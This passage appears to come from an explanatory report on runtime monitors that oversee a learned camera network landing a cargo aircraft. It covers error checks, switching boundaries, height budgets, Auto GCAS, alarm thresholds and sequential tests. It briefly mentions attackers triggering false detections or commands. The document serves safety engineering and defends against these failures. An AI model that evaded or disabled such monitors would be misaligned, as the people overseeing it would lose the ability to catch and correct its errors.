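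Beyer Bruvik and colleagues extend the method to calculate a *protection level*, an upper bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if a fault has passed the residual check. The monitor compares it with the *alert limit*, the largest position error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is 12 m and the alert limit is 10 m, the aircraft must stop relying on the camera position, even if the residuals are small.

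The calculation requires a list of possible faults and their probabilities. Without that list, the bound would be infinite, because an error that fits the geometry can be arbitrarily large. The protection level is therefore only as reliable as the list. If the designers assume that at most one corner is wrong at a time, the bound does not cover the taxiway case.

The monitor can also compare the network's current estimate with its estimates from earlier images. At 40 m/s and 30 images a second, the aircraft moves 1.3 m between images, so a 20 m sideways jump in the estimated position must be an error. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a tiny change in the image might correct, from errors that persist because the network had little training data for the situation or the task is harder there. Comparing successive estimates catches the isolated errors, and would also catch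 the moment the network switches from the runway to the taxiway. But if the network has followed the taxiway since the first image, its estimate changes smoothly as the aircraft approaches, so there is no jump to detect.

### Comparing the network with another sensor

Comparing the camera's position with the satellite position can reveal the 20 m shift that passed the geometry check. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 3 m for the satellite receiver and 0.6 m for the camera. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.6²), or about 3.1 m. A 20 m disagreement is 6.5 standard deviations, well above the limit of 2.6 that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. A 5 m error is only 1.6 standard deviations and would usually pass.

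When the monitor compares two sensors, the less accurate one limits how small an error it can detect. Satellite navigation can show that the network has chosen the wrong strip of tarmac, but it may not reveal an error of a few metres just before touchdown. A disagreement between the sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. The disagreement alone may justify a go-around, but that manoeuvre may rely on the same satellite receiver.

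The comparison is only meaningful if the second position is independent of the camera. Many navigation systems combine satellite, inertial and camera measurements into a single estimate, so comparing the camera with that estimate would partly compare it with itself. *IM-GIV* (2024), a monitoring scheme for such a combined system, tests each sensor's residuals separately over a series of recent measurements. However, because the residuals all come from the combined estimate, a large camera error could also distort the satellite residuals. The scheme's design settings, which are not measured results, allow a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour and a missed-detection probability of 1 in 1,000 per hour.

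Comparison is harder when the network looks for other aircraft, because no map shows where they are. Transponder signals can confirm some detections, but not every aircraft sends them. Cima and colleagues propose monitoring flight conditions and image quality, including brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image. Sun glare can hide an aircraft in one corner while the image as a whole looks normal. Cima and colleagues also want developers to estimate how often an unfamiliar image would go undetected.

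A hazard analysis of a system that advises pilots about nearby traffic shows why detection matters. Wrong guidance is a minor failure if the crew receives a warning, but it is hazardous if the crew receives no warning and another aircraft poses a threat.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor, because a network can be wrong about a familiar image and right about an unfamiliar one. They argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it rejects.

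They tested how much this matters by running two designs of image-classification network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of objects, some were altered by changes such as blur or brightness, and some were manipulated to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. With new kinds of objects, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. With altered and manipulated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

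One of their examples shows how hard it is to define "unfamiliar". Doubling the brightness of the images reduced a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, but rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. These were small pictures of animals and vehicles, so the percentages do not apply to runways. The distinction between an unfamiliar image and a wrong answer still applies, since both monitors that Dario and colleagues compared missed most errors on ordinary runway images.

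Cima and colleagues regard detecting unfamiliar inputs as essential for certification, because the evidence of a network's performance does not cover them. Rejecting an unfamiliar image is therefore a reasonable precaution, even if the network would have answered correctly. However, such a detector does not address the concern about errors on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues would keep the existing techniques but judge them by the errors they catch. When defining what is normal, they would also leave out training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With a box method, leaving such images out brought a small improvement, raising the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in the share of rejections that were mistaken.

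Later work has mostly supported the objection:

- *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same criterion and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.
- *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts test images by how much they differ from the training data. Most detectors perform much better when the content is very different, which suggests that they would struggle with a taxiway that closely resembles a runway.
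- *TrustLoRA* (2025) combines the two goals by rejecting both unknown objects and altered images that the network misclassifies. It describes detecting failures on altered images as quite difficult.
- *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the features of a network trained for one task are a poor basis for deciding whether an input is new.

A manufacturer should therefore measure how reliably the monitor recognises inputs outside the tested range and, separately, how many of the network's errors it catches within that range, because a good result on the first measure is not evidence of a good result on the second.

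### When there is no single correct answer

Engineers can establish afterwards what the camera network's correct answer was, because the runway is in one place. A learned component that plans or decides may have several correct answers. For example, if a learned planner has to choose a route around a storm to another airport after a go-around, passing to the left or to the right may be equally safe.

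When there is more than one good route, a monitor can't reliably detect errors by comparing the learned planner's route with a conventional planner's. One might pass a storm on the left and the other on the right without either being wrong, and the average of their routes would lead straight into the storm. Low confidence is also ambiguous, since a planner may give each of two good routes a score of 50%. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can still check the information the planner receives, but not whether its plan is sensible.

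As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor has to check the consequences of the AI's decisions. It can predict the flight path and test whether the aircraft stays clear of terrain, storms and other traffic, remains within its performance limits and lands with enough fuel. Cofer's collision-avoidance tests used this kind of check.

The monitor should check that each decision leaves the aircraft a safe alternative, as well as checking for immediate danger, because a series of harmless decisions can leave it without one. Suppose the aircraft has 60 minutes of fuel, the alternate airport is 25 minutes away, and it must land with 30 minutes of fuel in reserve. It then needs 55 minutes of fuel when it diverts. If the planner orders a 4-minute hold, 56 minutes remain and the aircraft can still divert, but a second 4-minute hold would leave only 52. The monitor should reject the second hold, even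 though nothing dangerous would happen during it, because it would take the aircraft outside Sha's recovery region, which here means having enough fuel to divert and keep the reserve.

Such a monitor catches plans that break a written limit. It accepts plans that are legal but poor, such as a needlessly long detour, and plans that break a rule nobody wrote down. If it uses the same weather data as the planner, it also accepts a route through a storm that is missing from that data.

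Cima and colleagues doubt that a simple monitor can always recognise an unsafe situation. If the monitor must understand traffic, weather and runway obstructions as well as the main system does, they think the effort would be better spent on making the main system reliable. They add that even a perfect monitor would only detect the planner's failures, without making the planner work. Their own designs use the learned component only to interpret single images and leave tracking over time to conventional software. On the cargo aircraft, the network would find the runway and a rule-based program would choose the diversion, so engineers could compare the only learned output with a known position.

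## What is the latest safe moment to intervene?

The monitor can wait until one decision cycle before the fallback could no longer keep the aircraft safe. It needs this margin because it checks at intervals, and the learned component stays in control until the next check. On the cargo aircraft's approach, an automatic go-around can correct an error with 3 m to spare if the error begins at least 9 m above the ground, about four seconds before touchdown.

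### Safe is not the same as recoverable

An aircraft's state is its position, height, speed and direction of motion. The *safe set* contains every state in which the aircraft is breaking no safety limit at that instant. The *recoverable set*, which is Sha's recovery region, contains the safe states from which the fallback would keep the aircraft safe from then on if it took over immediately. An aircraft 1 m above a taxiway and sinking at 2.1 m/s is in the safe set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable set because no go-around can stop it from touching down.

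The *switching boundary* lies just inside the edge of the recoverable set. In symbols, let *S* be the safe set and *x* the current state. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state *t* seconds after the fallback takes over at *x*. The recoverable set is then:

*R* = {*x* : *φ*(*t*, *x*) is in *S* for every *t* ≥ 0}

Let Δ be the time until the monitor's next decision could take effect, and let Reach(*x*, Δ) be all the states the aircraft could enter before then with the learned component in control. The rule is:

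- if all of Reach(*x*, Δ) lies inside *R*, leave the learned component in control;
- otherwise, switch to the fallback now.

Designers differ in what they assume the component will do during that time. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter that predicts the state one interval ahead from the command the main controller has just proposed. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, allows for any command. It switches if the robot could leave the safe set within two checking periods, because by the next check the robot might be less than one period from leaving it.

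The rule is safe but can be too cautious. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the rule forbids safe use of the untrusted controller. The rule can also be too cautious during landing. In the last few metres of every normal landing, a go-around can no longer keep the wheels off the ground. If the designers counted all contact with the ground as unsafe, the monitor would abort every approach. They have to count a gentle touchdown on the correct runway as safe, so the monitor must have that runway's location.

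### The height budget for the landing

For a vertical descent, the boundary reduces to a sum:

minimum height = *v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the sink rate, and the three times are for detecting the error, confirming it and switching to the fallback. The aircraft keeps sinking at *v* during these times. Once the go-around takes effect, it accelerates upwards at *a*, so its descent stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average sink rate while it slows is *v*/2, so it loses a further *v*²/(2*a*) of height.

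Suppose the three times add up to 1.8 seconds and the upward acceleration is 0.98 m/s², a tenth of gravity. With a margin of 3 m, the minimum height is:

2.1 × 1.8 + 2.1²/(2 × 0.98) + 3 = 3.78 + 2.25 + 3 = 9.03 m

| Stage | Illustrative duration | Height lost | Height remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error begins | – | – | 9.03 m |
| Detection | 0.5 s | 1.05 m | 7.98 m |
| Confirmation over several images | 1.0 s | 2.10 m | 5.88 m |
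| Switching | 0.3 s | 0.63 m | 5.25 m |
| Stopping the descent | 2.1 s | 2.25 m | 3.00 m |

The 9 m limit is the height at which the error begins. By the time the switch operates, the aircraft is below 6 m. If the error begins between 9 and 6 m, the aircraft still avoids the ground but uses up some of its margin. If it begins below 6 m, the wheels touch the ground before the descent stops. The network's ODD ends at about 8 m, so only the last half-second of its working range lies below the 9 m limit. A designer could require every check to have passed by 9 m, and a go-around if any has not.

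If a remote pilot replaces the automatic switch and needs 10 seconds more, the aircraft sinks another 21 m in that time, which raises the minimum height to about 30 m. The remote pilot therefore cannot respond in time to an error that begins in the last 14 seconds of the approach, compared with the last four for the automatic switch.

The sink rate has the largest effect because it appears in two terms and is squared in one of them. If a downdraught doubled it to 4.2 m/s, the minimum would rise from 9 m to almost 20 m. The height of anything under the aircraft must also be added. If the aircraft has drifted under the network's control towards a taxiway where an airliner with a 12 m high tail is parked, the minimum is 21 m.

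### Two ways to compute the boundary

A real aircraft also moves sideways, turns and meets gusts, so a single sum is not enough. One approach is *forward simulation*, in which a computer simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state several times a second and checks that the path stays clear of everything. A single simulated path covers only one set of conditions, so *reachability analysis* covers all the paths possible within stated limits on wind, measurement error and aircraft response.

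For the landing, suppose the sink rate could be as high as 2.6 m/s, the upward acceleration as low as 0.7 m/s², and the measured height 1 m too high. If all three occur together, the minimum height rises from 9 m to about 13.5 m. If the 3 m margin was meant to cover these same uncertainties, the designer can now reduce it to avoid counting them twice.

Reachability analysis is difficult because it requires so much computation. If engineers describe the aircraft with six variables and divide each into 100 steps, they must examine a trillion states. They can do much of this before the flight and store the result, but they may have to simplify the model of the aircraft first.

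The other approach uses a *control barrier function*, a formula *b*(*x*) that is zero or positive inside the set the aircraft must stay in and negative outside it. For the vertical part of the landing, with *z* as height and *m* as the margin, a suitable formula is:

*b*(*x*) = *z* − *v*²/(2*a*) − *m*

This is the height left over after stopping the descent. The barrier condition limits how quickly it may shrink:

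d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *b*(*x*)

The constant *α* is positive, and the designer chooses it. When there is plenty of height left, *b* may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so the aircraft never crosses the boundary. With *α* at 0.2 per second, an aircraft sinking at 2.1 m/s would face these limits:

| Height | *b*(*x*) | What the condition demands |
|---|---|---|
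| 15.75 m | 10.5 m | The sink rate must not increase |
| 10.5 m | 5.25 m | Upward acceleration of at least 0.49 m/s² |
| 5.25 m | 0 | The full 0.98 m/s² of the go-around |

The last height matches the point in the height budget where the go-around takes effect, because this formula leaves out the 1.8 seconds of delay. A designer would have to add the delay separately.

A barrier function suits a filter that corrects commands gradually, as the blending software on the X-62 did. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) describes such a filter, which passes on the desired command unchanged whenever it is safe. On the cargo aircraft, a filter like this would have to stop resisting the descent once the aircraft was properly lined up with the correct runway. Otherwise, the aircraft could never land.

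The methods make different assumptions:

| | Single forward simulation | Reachability analysis | Basic barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Blows as the simulation assumes | Stays within stated limits | Follows the model, unless the designer adds a worst-case allowance |
| Sensor error | The starting state is correct | The true state lies within a stated range | The measurements are correct, unless the designer adds a margin |
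| Aircraft response | The aircraft flies the simulated manoeuvre | The response stays within stated limits | The controls can always deliver what the condition demands |

All of them fail if their assumptions don't hold. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore recommends a backup controller even for a system with a barrier function. The backup takes over if an effect missing from the model pushes the system out of the safe set, or if the computer finds no command that satisfies the condition.

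A better fallback moves the boundary outwards, so the monitor can intervene later. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes this as a trade-off in which more work on the fallback before operation means less interference by the monitor during operation. If our go-around could also steer around an obstacle, for example, the monitor could let the network continue in places where a straight climb would not clear it.

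Engineers can also have a computer learn a switching rule by trial and error. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a rule learned this way in a realistic flight simulator consistently outperformed one designed by hand. But the switching rule is then a learned component, which would have to meet the monitor's assurance level.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

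The US Air Force already uses a system that takes control only at the last moment, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The manufacturer's description, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

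Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists three design rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the ground-collision avoidance system's purpose, but it is also its lowest priority. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the system therefore does nothing if it cannot be sure that there is a danger or that acting would help. Unnecessary recoveries could distract or disorient pilots, who may turn the system off if they experience too many.

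The system finds the last moment by prediction:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and height from satellite and other navigation data.
2. It predicts the flight path, taking account of how the aircraft can perform.
3. It compares the path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
4. If a collision is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
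5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

Intervention has to be automatic because a diving aircraft loses height too quickly to wait for an unconscious pilot to recover. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s sinks at 100 m/s. A 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g of upward acceleration after gravity, so stopping the descent takes about 130 m, and every second of delay adds another 100 m. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that a pilot who blacks out in a tight turn is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. The aircraft would descend 2,700 m in those 27 seconds.

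Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system recovered it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack, activating "at the very last possible second".

In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. That is a strong record for a test programme, but if those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 560. That figure also doesn't include cases in which the system acted when it should not have.

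In the latest published count, from 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The count appears in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's purchase of the system. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals on its website. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

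These totals cover only the F-16. The Aviationist gives a 2022 count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of three F-22 incidents as completely confirmed. Since the F-16 count was already 12 in 2022, the newest figure may be an outdated minimum. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. Even so, a dozen saved aircraft are good evidence that a machine can correctly choose the last moment to intervene in real emergencies.

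The US Navy has since tested a similar system on older F/A-18s. The system warns the pilot first and intervenes only if the pilot does not respond. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports 64 flights and 177 test points. Testers used 16 of the flights to check that the system would not act unnecessarily over desert and mountains. These aircraft have manual throttles, so the system can pull up but cannot add power. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

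### Why the cause of the error does not matter

Auto GCAS works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. It only needs to predict where the aircraft is going and whether the recovery will still work.

The same is true of a monitor that watches the state of the cargo aircraft. Its height budget depends on the sink rate, some delays and go-around performance, but not on the network. Fog, a software fault or a hacker's false command could put the aircraft in the same place at the same speed, and the same go-around would be the right response. This makes the state monitor a valuable backstop for the monitors of conditions, inputs and internal signals, which can miss many of the network's errors. It is also simple enough for engineers to develop to level A.

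Its weakness is that it detects an error only once the flight path has become dangerous, and only if its data include the danger. Every landing approach is also a predicted collision with the ground, a problem Auto GCAS does not have to solve in a dive. The cargo aircraft's monitor therefore needs the corridor to the correct runway as well as a terrain map.

Some other features of Auto GCAS do not carry over to a learned component:

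- The order of the rules assumes a trustworthy pilot. When Auto GCAS is unsure, doing nothing leaves a trained person in control. On the cargo aircraft, it would leave an unproven network in control with nobody watching.
- A fighter can pull up far harder than a cargo aircraft, whose go-around in our example provides only a tenth of gravity.
- The F-16's system rarely has to act. Twelve saves in about 12 years on more than 600 aircraft is very roughly one per 600 aircraft-years. If fog misled a landing network every week, the monitor would have far more opportunities to fail.
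- A pilot who regains consciousness can fly normally again. A network that gets control back in the same fog will probably make the same mistake.

### Intervene late or restrict early?

The switching boundary is the latest moment at which the monitor may act, but not necessarily the best one. When fog causes errors in the camera network's output one nautical mile from the runway, the aircraft is 97 m up. That is 88 m above the minimum, so the monitor could wait another 42 seconds.

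There are good reasons to wait. The fog may be a small patch, and the network may find the runway again. More images would help distinguish a real error from a glitch. The operator also wants to avoid unnecessary go-arounds, which use fuel, put the aircraft back into traffic and carry their own risks.

But a last-moment intervention depends on every assumption in the calculation. If the engine took two seconds longer than expected to respond, the aircraft would lose another 4.2 m, which is more than the margin. The fallback also has to work the first time, because if the go-around failed to start at 9 m, nobody would have time to try something else. A remote pilot would still have time if it failed to start at 97 m.

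Early restriction is a compromise that leaves the AI in control but gives it more room for error. Lowering speed works very well on the ground, where halving a taxiing aircraft's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. In the Boeing taxiing tests, the system could slow the aircraft before stopping it. Lowering speed helps less in the air, where slowing the approach from 40 to 35 m/s reduces the minimum height only from 9 m to 8 m and brings the aircraft closer to its stall speed.

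Wider spacing can be more useful. If the cargo aircraft stays 5 km behind the aircraft ahead instead of 3 km, there are 50 more seconds for the runway to clear or for a supervisor to respond. But if every aircraft kept that distance, the runway could handle only about 29 landings an hour instead of 48.

Designers can use both approaches. An early restriction disrupts the flight less than an override, so the monitor can impose it on weaker evidence, such as a rising uncertainty estimate. The switching boundary remains a hard limit that no signal from the network can postpone. Fog on the approach takes the aircraft outside its ODD, so a restriction is not enough. The monitor should order the go-around at 97 m, even though the height budget would allow it to wait.

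## How sure must the monitor be before it intervenes?

On an approach, the monitor should often intervene long before it is sure. If a needless go-around does little harm and a needed one prevents a crash, even a 1% chance of a dangerous failure can justify going around. The monitor should require a much higher probability of failure when the intervention is dangerous or when there is time to collect better evidence.

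### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous failure if the monitor does nothing. Let *H* be the harm of a needless intervention and *B* the harm that a needed one avoids. Intervening then has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The benefit is larger when:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *B* equals *H*, the threshold is 50%. If *B* is 99 times *H*, it is 1%.

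*B* counts only the harm avoided by acting now instead of at the next opportunity, so the threshold changes during the flight. In the illustrative figures below, one unit is the harm of a needless go-around from 97 m:

| Situation | Intervention | *H* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, with plenty of fuel | Disconnect a learned route planner and divert | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Approach, at 97 m | Go-around | 1 | 99 | 1% |
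| Approach, at 6 m | Go-around | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |
| Last metres, at 2 m | Go-around | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |

In cruise, a bad route usually takes minutes to become dangerous, so the monitor can check again before acting. At 97 m it can also wait a little, but a go-around disrupts the flight less than a diversion. Under the height budget, 6 m is the lowest height at which the monitor can order a go-around with the full 3 m margin, so *B* is almost the entire harm of a crash. At 2 m the wheels will hit the ground even if the monitor orders a go-around. The go-around may then turn a normal landing into an accident, and it prevents less harm if the landing was already going wrong.

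The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so designers can set it without putting an exact value on a crash. They still need to get the ratio roughly right, because a tenfold error in it moves a low threshold about tenfold. Hard limits, such as those of the ODD, are still necessary because nobody has good evidence for *p* outside them.

*H* can grow with repetition. The first needless go-around uses some fuel, but the third may leave too little to reach another airport. Torens and colleagues similarly note that if their landing-site detector wrongly reports a person on the site, the error is not immediately unsafe as long as the aircraft has an alternative, but it becomes unsafe when the alternatives run out. An attacker could cause false detections at several sites at once.

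### Most alarms will be false

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 approaches involve a dangerous failure. The monitor catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe approaches:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The monitor classifies 99% of approaches correctly, but only about 1% of its alarms are true because safe approaches outnumber dangerous ones by 10,000 to 1.

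Such an alarm can still be worth acting on. At 6 m, a 1% chance of failure is about 50 times the threshold, so the aircraft should go around. At 97 m, the same chance is close to the threshold, and another second of evidence would be useful. In cruise, an alarm with the same reliability would not justify a diversion.

On a runway that handles 48 landings an hour, false alarms would cause a go-around about every two hours, and each one would take up another landing slot. These go-arounds would probably cluster, because the low sun that confuses the monitor on one aircraft will also affect the next.

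Each go-around also carries some risk. In this example, the monitor does more harm than good if more than about 1 in 100 needless go-arounds leads to an accident as serious as those it prevents. That leaves a wide margin. But if the network improves so that only 1 approach in a million is dangerous, the same monitor will order about 10,000 needless go-arounds for each failure it catches, and the tolerable accident rate falls to 1 in 10,000. So as the network becomes more reliable, the monitor needs a lower false alarm rate.

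*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated this kind of break-even point for simulated robot arms. When a monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped, reset and tried again. The arms failed on 11% to 14% of attempts in the main tests, far more often than would be acceptable for an aircraft. Yet even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even with false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor had a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01% and an actual rate of 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better than using it.

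The robots' failures were all timeouts, which wasted little more than time, so *B* was small compared with *H*. A crash does far more harm, so these percentages do not apply to aircraft. The result still shows why a manufacturer should not choose a monitor by its detection score alone. The real monitors did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor demonstrably beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

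Tests with many failures can also make alarms look more reliable than they will be in service. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated taxiing aircraft braked to a stop when its monitor detected unreliable perception. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The simulations included heavy weather that badly degraded the camera's estimates. In normal service, where such conditions are rarer, a smaller share of the stops would be necessary.

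### How people respond to nuisance alerts

A remote supervisor who receives 100 false alarms for each true one may stop taking them seriously. Alaskan pilots reacted similarly to the *terrain awareness and warning system* (TAWS), which uses satellite position and a terrain database to warn of high ground.

*Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan* (Frantz, 2018), written for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of a 2016 crash near Togiak, describes the problem. The terrain warning system began en-route alerts when terrain ahead was within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, but the rules allowed daytime visual flights as low as 500 feet above the ground. A legal flight could therefore trigger constant alerts. The company's pilots routinely silenced them, and the company gave no formal guidance on doing so. A simulation of the accident flight produced almost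 continuous alerts, and the crew had probably switched off the alerts on the actual flight.

The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators' conclusion that silencing the alerts removed "a margin of safety". The NTSB also criticised the design because the alerts stayed off until a pilot restored them. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* describes other Alaskan crashes, besides the one at Togiak, in which pilots had silenced the system. The FAA later warned operators that routinely using the switch to silence alerts leads to complacency.

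The equipment worked as designed, but its alert limit conflicted with how pilots were allowed to fly, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. An ODD limit that the cargo aircraft regularly crosses on safe approaches would have the same effect on a supervisor.

The developers of Auto GCAS tried to avoid nuisance recoveries by measuring what pilots would accept. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers defined *time available* as zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded from the pilots' choices that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system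 off.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what alternatives people have when the monitor intervenes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* contrasts Auto GCAS with a lift door, which can reopen needlessly because passengers can almost always take the stairs. The cargo aircraft at 97 m is more like the lift because it can try the approach again.

### Waiting for more evidence

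A *persistence rule* has the monitor act only after it flags several images in a row. Suppose the rule requires five flags, the camera delivers 30 images a second, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good images. If the errors are independent, the chance of five false flags in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The last 46 seconds of the approach contain 1,380 images, so the rule would cause a needless go-around about once in 7 million approaches. If the monitor flags every image during a real failure, the rule delays its response by less than a sixth of a second.

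Real errors are rarely independent, because successive images show almost the same scene. A shadow that triggers a false flag in one image will probably do so in the next. The table shows how much this matters, with the monitor wrongly flagging 1% of good images in every row:

| How the false flags occur | Needless go-arounds under the five-image rule |
|---|---|
| Independently in each image | About 1 in 7 million approaches |
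| In bursts, with a 90% chance that one false flag follows another | About 6 in 10 approaches |
| On every image of 1 approach in 100, and never on the others | 1 in 100 approaches |

Requiring 30 bad images in a row would reduce the second figure to about 6 in 100, but it would delay intervention by one second, during which the aircraft would descend 2.1 m. It would not change the third figure. Manufacturers should therefore measure false alarms per approach using complete recorded approaches, rather than calculate them from the rate per image.

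Correlation also affects missed detections. If the monitor misses 10% of bad images and the misses are independent, it will miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But if one kind of taxiway causes all the misses, the monitor may miss every image on an approach to it.

Another weakness of the persistence rule is that a single unflagged image restarts the count. The three monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment had detection rates of roughly 50%. At 50%, getting five flags in a row takes an average of 62 images, even if the images are independent. That is about two seconds, twice the confirmation time in the height budget.

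A *sequential test* keeps the evidence from earlier images and acts as soon as the total is strong enough. One version, the *cumulative sum test*, could work like this:

1. Engineers estimate how often the monitor flags an image during a failure, say 50%, and during normal flight, say 1%.
2. A flag is 50 times as likely during a failure, so it adds log₁₀(50), or 1.7 points.
3. An unflagged image is about half as likely during a failure (0.5/0.99), so it subtracts 0.3 points.
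4. The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long run of good images would build up credit and delay the detection of a new failure.
5. The monitor intervenes when the total reaches 10.

During a failure, the total rises by an average of 0.7 points per image and reaches the limit of 10 after about 15 images, or half a second. If the images are independent, this limit produces no more false alarms than the five-image rule, but it detects the failure about four times as fast. The aircraft loses about 1 m of height before the monitor detects the failure, compared with 4.3 m under the five-image rule.

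Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Like the persistence rule, the test also fails when errors are correlated, because it counts 15 images of one shadow as 15 separate pieces of evidence. Designers can give repeated images less weight or require evidence of a different kind. For example, low contrast and a growing disagreement with the satellite position are much less likely to share a harmless cause than two low-contrast images in a row.

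Even a carefully chosen limit may produce a different false-alarm rate on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors' limits to produce false alarms on 5% of successful attempts, but one type of monitor averaged 26.5% on attempts held out for testing.

### A ladder of responses

The monitor does not have to choose between doing nothing and taking control. A milder response has a smaller *H*, so it needs less evidence:

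| Response | Evidence needed | Time needed | Example on the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A single flag | None | Log one image with low contrast |
| Alert | Repeated flags, but rare enough for the supervisor to take them seriously | At least 10 seconds for a person to understand and respond | Report that the camera and satellite positions are moving apart |
| Restrict | A sustained trend, such as rising uncertainty | Long enough for the restriction to take effect | Order a go-around at 60 m unless the trend has reversed |
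| Override | A failure probability above *H*/(*H* + *B*), or the crossing of a hard limit | 1.3 seconds to confirm and switch, then 2.1 seconds to stop the descent | Go around now |

The monitor does not have to follow the steps in order. It can skip the alert in the last seconds of an approach, and must skip it at Level 3B.

When there is more time, a count over a longer period can help a person decide. The design for the German Aerospace Center's drone tests included a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, which the pilot could use to decide whether to abort. On our approach, the aircraft would descend 63 m in that time. Torens and colleagues also suggest several warning levels before the aircraft leaves its ODD, so that the pilot has time to prepare.

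The robot experiments give some evidence for milder responses. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a complete reset, the added penalty from intervening fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The main tests still did not show that using the monitors was better than never intervening, so a gentler response cannot fully make up for poor alarms.

Overriding a component also assumes that the aircraft can manage without it. Fenn and colleagues point out that a monitor that disconnects a function implicitly treats losing that function as less serious than receiving wrong output from it. This is true for a camera network at 97 m, when the aircraft can still go around, but may not be at 2 m or in an emergency landing with too little fuel for another attempt.

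The monitor also needs a rule for relaxing an intervention. *Hysteresis* means using a stricter condition for returning to normal operation than for leaving it, as with the separate path-angle limits described earlier. In the sequential test, the monitor could impose a restriction when the total reaches 5 but lift it only after the total has stayed at zero for five seconds. This prevents chattering, the rapid switching back and forth that can wear out the controls and interrupt other equipment.

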